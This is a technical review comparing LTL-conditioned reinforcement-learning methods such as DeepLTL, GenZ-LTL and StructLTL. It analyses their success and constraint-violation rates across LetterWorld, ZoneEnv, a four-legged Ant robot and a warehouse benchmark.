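DeepLTL and RAD-embeddings have nearly the same success rate in LetterWorld but fail in different ways. The DeepLTL agent rarely enters a forbidden square but often fails to finish. The RAD-embeddings agent finishes more often but commits about six times as many violations. Its successful episodes also take more than twice as many moves, so it crosses more squares where it could make a mistake.

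DeepLTL shows the same pattern on the four LetterWorld tasks that Guo and colleagues designed to be harder. It succeeded in 76 per cent of episodes, violated the formula in 1 per cent, and did neither in the remaining 23 per cent. Guo and colleagues attribute this to sequences longer than those DeepLTL was trained on. Loops caused by deterministic actions are at least as likely a cause, since DeepLTL also scored well below the results in its own paper on the easier tasks, and that paper used sampled actions.

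In ZoneEnv, about half of DeepLTL's failures on the tasks in the table were violations. It did worst on the only one of the four harder tasks that can be violated:

¬(magenta ∨ yellow) U (blue ∧ (¬green U (yellow ∧ F (green ∧ (¬blue U magenta)))))

Here DeepLTL succeeded in 78 per cent of episodes and committed violations in 12 per cent, compared with 97 per cent and 1 per cent for GenZ-LTL. With 500 episodes each, that is about 60 episodes with violations against 5, which is too large a difference to be due to chance.

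The length of this task probably isn't the main reason for DeepLTL's violations. One of the easier tasks, ¬(magenta ∨ yellow) U (blue ∧ F green), begins with the same ban, and DeepLTL violated it in 9 per cent of episodes. The increase from 9 to 12 per cent is smaller than the standard deviation of 5 percentage points between training runs on the longer task. DeepLTL's robot seems to have trouble reaching blue while avoiding two colours, whatever the task requires afterwards.

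RAD-embeddings violated the longer task in 2 per cent of episodes but succeeded in only 62 per cent. Its successful episodes took an average of 680 of the 1,000 available steps, compared with 388 for GenZ-LTL, so many of its unsuccessful episodes probably ran out of time. RAD-embeddings would rank close to GenZ-LTL on this task if judged only by violation rate.

LTL2Action committed violations in 49 per cent of episodes and succeeded in 8 per cent. Its policy receives the avoid clause as part of the formula, so having that clause in the input is not enough to prevent violations.

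### Endless tasks

The six endless tasks that Guo and colleagues used are a harder test of avoidance, because they all include a permanent ban and their episodes are ten times as long. In LetterWorld, GenZ-LTL's violation rate was zero, to two decimals, on all three tasks. DeepLTL's rates were 4, 9 and 9 per cent, and GCRL-LTL's were 18, 30 and 30 per cent. In ZoneEnv, violations occurred in 3 to 7 per cent of episodes for GenZ-LTL, 13 to 39 per cent for DeepLTL and 14 to 40 per cent for GCRL-LTL.

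The difference between the methods is larger than these rates alone indicate, because GenZ-LTL's agents also did more of the task in the same time. On G F blue ∧ G F green ∧ G ¬(yellow ∨ magenta), GenZ-LTL's robot averaged 55.16 accepting visits (completed rounds of blue and green) and had a violation rate of 7 per cent, while DeepLTL's robot averaged 30.03 visits and had a rate of 39 per cent.

Suppose every round carries the same risk p. The probability of getting through N rounds without a violation is then (1 − p)^N, so p is approximately −ln(1 − violation rate) / N:

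- DeepLTL: −ln(0.61) / 30.03 ≈ 0.016, or one violation in about 60 rounds
- GenZ-LTL: −ln(0.93) / 55.16 ≈ 0.0013, or one violation in about 760 rounds

DeepLTL's risk per round is about 12 times as high as GenZ-LTL's, although its violation rate per episode is less than six times as high. The per-round risks are rough estimates, because Guo and colleagues averaged the visits only over episodes without a violation. If those episodes had easier layouts, in which the robot also completes more rounds, N is too large and the true risk per round is higher than estimated. This would affect DeepLTL more, because the average leaves out 39 per cent of its episodes but only 7 per cent of GenZ-LTL's.

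DeepLTL's 39 per cent violation rate, spread evenly over the longer episodes, is about 5 per cent per 1,000 steps. This is similar to its rate on the finite tasks, so the robot does not seem to commit violations more often per step on endless tasks.

On the task that requires blue, yellow and green and forbids only magenta, DeepLTL's violation rate was 38 per cent, almost the same as with two forbidden colours. This is surprising, because forbidding one colour instead of two should make violations less common. GenZ-LTL's rate did fall, from 7 to 3 per cent.

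DeepLTL's trimming of its avoid sets might explain this. It took about 333 steps per round on the first task and 636 on the second, so at γ = 0.998 the discounted value of a round is about 0.51 on the first task and 0.28 on the second. If the program counts a dead end as 0 and scores one round, only the second value is below the threshold of 0.4, so only the second task would lose its ban at the start of a round. However, GCRL-LTL doesn't trim its avoid conditions, and its rate didn't fall either, going from 37 to 40 per cent. Trimming can't be the whole explanation unless the two methods have similar rates for different reasons.

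On the third ZoneEnv task, the robot must settle in yellow and never touch another colour. GenZ-LTL's violation rate was 3 per cent and DeepLTL's was 13 per cent. In episodes without a violation, GenZ-LTL's robot spent an average of the last 8,136 of 10,000 steps in yellow, and DeepLTL's spent the last 7,337. A robot that has settled in yellow is unlikely to touch another colour, which may be why DeepLTL's violation rate is so much lower here than on the tasks that keep the robot moving.

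### Longer instructions

The two groups disagree about how well DeepLTL handles long instructions. Jackermeier and Abate tested random LetterWorld tasks with 12 letters to reach, and others with six steps and one letter to avoid at each step.

| Task | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach 12 letters in order | 89% | 93% | 98% |
| Six reach-avoid steps | 13% | 62% | 95% |

The drop between the rows shows how much harder avoidance makes the task for each method. If every step carries the same risk of failure, GCRL-LTL fails on about 0.6 per cent of steps without a ban (0.93 ≈ 0.994¹²) and nearly 8 per cent with one (0.62 ≈ 0.923⁶). DeepLTL's failure rate rises from about 0.2 to 0.9 per cent per step.

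GCRL-LTL's 62 per cent is no better than the score expected of an agent that ignores its bans. By the rough calculation in the previous section, an agent walking straight to its goal would step on a single forbidden letter about 7 per cent of the time, so it would get through six steps without a breach in about 65 per cent of episodes (0.93⁶). GCRL-LTL's score is therefore no evidence that its run-time rule helped on these tasks. DeepLTL's 95 per cent is far above what luck would produce.

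Guo and colleagues came to a different conclusion about DeepLTL in ZoneEnv. They tested reach-only chains of up to 12 zones and reach-avoid chains of up to five subgoals, with 2,000 steps per episode. DeepLTL's performance fell quickly as the chains grew, and LTL2Action did better than DeepLTL on the reach-only chains. GenZ-LTL kept a high success rate and a violation rate close to zero. GCRL-LTL did worst on the reach-only chains, mainly because it was too slow to finish in time.

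The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because the tests differ in more than length. One forbidden letter covers two of LetterWorld's 49 squares, whereas each step of the ZoneEnv chains forbids two of the four colours, or half the zones in the arena. DeepLTL also trained on sequences of up to three steps in LetterWorld but only up to two in ZoneEnv. Still, its performance also fell on chains without any avoid clause, so avoidance can't fully explain the ZoneEnv result.

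Jackermeier and colleagues later trained StructLTL on sequences of at most two steps and tested it on chains of up to 12. Its success rate remained high and exceeded that of the other methods they tested. A policy can therefore receive the whole sequence and still handle instructions much longer than those it trained on.

### Crowded layouts

DeepLTL's success rate with five forbidden letters is 82 per cent, lower than its other LetterWorld scores, but this task is also much harder to pass by luck. An agent that ignored the ban would succeed in about 68 per cent of episodes. If all of DeepLTL's failures were violations, it avoided a little under half of the violations that such an agent would commit. The true share may be higher, because in some failed episodes DeepLTL may have simply not finished the task.

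Guo and colleagues found that GenZ-LTL had the highest success rate and the lowest violation rate in every ZoneEnv test with larger zones or more of them. With two forbidden colours, going from one zone per colour to five raises the number of forbidden zones from two to ten. Increasing the zone size from 0.4 to 0.6 multiplies each zone's area by 2.25.

Jackermeier and Abate tested crowding in FlatWorld with 8, 12, 16 and 20 regions, each a different colour. As regions were added, success rates generally fell for both DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL and varied more between training runs. They suggest that some policies never learned to reach every colour. If so, the extra failures would be mostly non-completion.

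The chessboard tests show how misleading an average over training runs can be. When Jackermeier and colleagues ran DeepLTL on a set of endless chessboard tasks, its success rate averaged 40 per cent, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points. Two policies that always succeed and three that never do would produce these figures. The early version of StructLTL averaged 86 per cent on the same tasks, with a standard deviation of 28 points, so it probably had at least one bad run too.

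### The four-legged robot

The largest gap between GenZ-LTL and DeepLTL comes from a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. Its policy controls eight joint torques and receives 40 numbers about the robot's own state, compared with two actions and 12 numbers for the point robot. On the five ZoneEnv tasks that can be violated, GenZ-LTL averaged 94 per cent success and 5 per cent violations, compared with 7 per cent success and 27 per cent violations for DeepLTL.

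DeepLTL scores poorly mainly because the robot fails to walk. Its best score was 24 per cent, on a task that the robot can complete by going straight to yellow, and its violation rate on that task was only 5 per cent. Most of the remaining episodes ended with the task unfinished. Guo and colleagues argue that the robot can't learn to coordinate its legs because DeepLTL has no explicit constraint against falling headfirst.

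An unsuitable training set-up could produce the same result. Guo and colleagues reused the point robot's training settings and network sizes for Ant, and trained both methods until performance stopped improving. They acknowledge that the networks may be too small for Ant. Using the same settings is fair only if they suit both methods equally well, and DeepLTL's curriculum and rewards were designed for a robot that does not have to learn how to move. Qiu and colleagues had trained GCRL-LTL on a four-legged robot in a different environment with no safety constraint, and it succeeded in 97 per cent of episodes on their simplest building task. Such a robot can therefore learn to walk to goals when there is no constraint.

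A fairer comparison would tune the network size and learning rate separately for each method, or start both from the same walking policy. Until someone runs such a comparison, the DeepLTL figures are weak evidence of how well DeepLTL would avoid zones with a robot that can walk.

GenZ-LTL's own figures are more informative, because they do not depend on how well anyone tuned DeepLTL. The constraint still works with Ant, which is harder to control than the point robot, but much less reliably. The average violation rate rose from 1 per cent with the point robot to 5 per cent with Ant. On the two tasks that begin by banning magenta and yellow, it rose from 2 to 9 per cent on one and from 1 to 8 per cent on the other.

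### Results from 2026

The StructLTL comparison used ten policies per method and 512 episodes per policy for each task, with 20 million training steps in the altered ZoneEnv and 200 million in the warehouse. Jackermeier and colleagues give success rates for each task, but they only plot violation rates over the course of training as an average across the tasks that can be violated. They describe StructLTL's violation rates as generally lower than the other methods'.

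On the five ordinary tasks in the altered ZoneEnv, StructLTL and GenZ-LTL both averaged 96 per cent success and DeepLTL averaged 92. On the three tasks that require looking ahead, StructLTL averaged 93 per cent, DeepLTL 85 and GenZ-LTL 55. GenZ-LTL's low score is not evidence of poor avoidance, because no finite episode can violate two of the three tasks. The robot can still fail to finish, for example if it visits purple first and the green zones vanish.

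A simpler test supports this explanation. On F purple ∧ F green, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 51 per cent of episodes, about what it would get by choosing the first colour at random. StructLTL succeeded in 95 per cent and DeepLTL in 90 per cent.

In the warehouse, StructLTL averaged 93 per cent over ten finite tasks, DeepLTL 77, and GenZ-LTL without its merged sensor readings 75. But StructLTL had no lead on the three tasks that begin with a ban:

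| Ban | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL, unmerged readings | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of region A and the door area until carrying a vase in region B | 95% | 84% | 95% |
| Stay out of the door area until in region A, then carry no vase until in region B | 99% | 91% | 99% |
| Carry no vase or crate until in region A | 88% | 93% | 80% |

StructLTL's advantage comes mostly from tasks that combine several conditions, such as carrying a particular object to a region and putting it down there. Some of these tasks also include bans that apply only in certain situations. In one, an agent that picks up a crate must stay out of regions A and B until it reaches the door area. StructLTL succeeded in 96 per cent of episodes, GenZ-LTL without merged readings in 71 and DeepLTL in 66. In another, an agent that picks up a crate must not put it down before reaching region B. StructLTL succeeded in 95 per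 cent of episodes, DeepLTL in 67 and GenZ-LTL without merged readings in 6. The success rates do not separate episodes in which the agent put the crate down too early from those in which it never delivered one.

Other results from 2026 do not report violations separately either. Abate and colleagues measured success rates and accepting visits for SemLTL, their method based on labelled automata. On the LetterWorld task ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U (d ∧ (¬e U f)))), SemLTL and DeepLTL both succeeded in 95 per cent of episodes, and LTL2Action succeeded in 73 per cent. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares DeepLTL with other methods on avoidance tasks. Some of its scores are negative, so they are probably average returns, which combine success, violations and speed in one number.

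In Jaxolotl, Jackermeier and colleagues found that GCRL-LTL did better than DeepLTL in LetterWorld, the reverse of the ranking in the DeepLTL paper. GCRL-LTL averaged 0.94 over ten tasks and DeepLTL 0.87. DeepLTL scored 0.73 and 0.53 on its two worst tasks, where GCRL-LTL scored 0.92 and 0.72. The result is credible because both of the people who wrote DeepLTL also worked on Jaxolotl and had no reason to make their own method look worse. It also suggests that implementation quality and task choice can change how the methods rank.

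### How far the rival groups agree

DeepLTL, GenZ-LTL and StructLTL each have the best overall results in the paper that introduced them. Abate and Jackermeier both worked on DeepLTL, StructLTL and SemLTL, so the 2026 comparisons with StructLTL and SemLTL are not independent of DeepLTL. The most useful check is therefore how a method performs when the other group runs it.

Four ZoneEnv tasks appear in three of the papers, with some colours renamed in the StructLTL paper. The table lists success rates in per cent, with the tasks in the same order throughout.

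| Paper | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLTL | 91, 90, 91, 98 | not tested |
| GenZ-LTL | 89, 88, 91, 97 | 99, 97, 99, 100 |
| StructLTL | 87, 85, 94, 96 | 92, 93, 99, 100 |

DeepLTL's scores are close in all three papers, so Guo and colleagues did not weaken it in ZoneEnv with the point robot. Their results on endless tasks also support this. On the task that bans only magenta, their DeepLTL robot completed 15.7 rounds in 10,000 steps, a similar rate to the original's 1.71 in 1,000.

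On the LetterWorld task that Abate and colleagues also used, however, DeepLTL succeeded in 97 per cent of episodes in its own paper, 95 per cent in theirs and 81 per cent in the rerun by Guo and colleagues. LTL2Action scored 72, 73 and 75 per cent in the same three papers. DeepLTL's low score in the rerun is therefore the exception, and its non-completion rate there is probably due more to deterministic actions than to the method.

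GenZ-LTL's low violation rates have less independent support. An episode cannot count as both a success and a violation, so the success rate sets an upper limit on the violation rate. On the third task in the table, Jackermeier and colleagues measured a 99 per cent success rate for GenZ-LTL, so its violation rate was at most about 1 per cent, in line with the original result. On the second task, which bans magenta and yellow before blue, they measured a 93 per cent success rate, so the violation rate could have been as high as 7 per cent. Guo and colleagues measured 2 per cent on that task.
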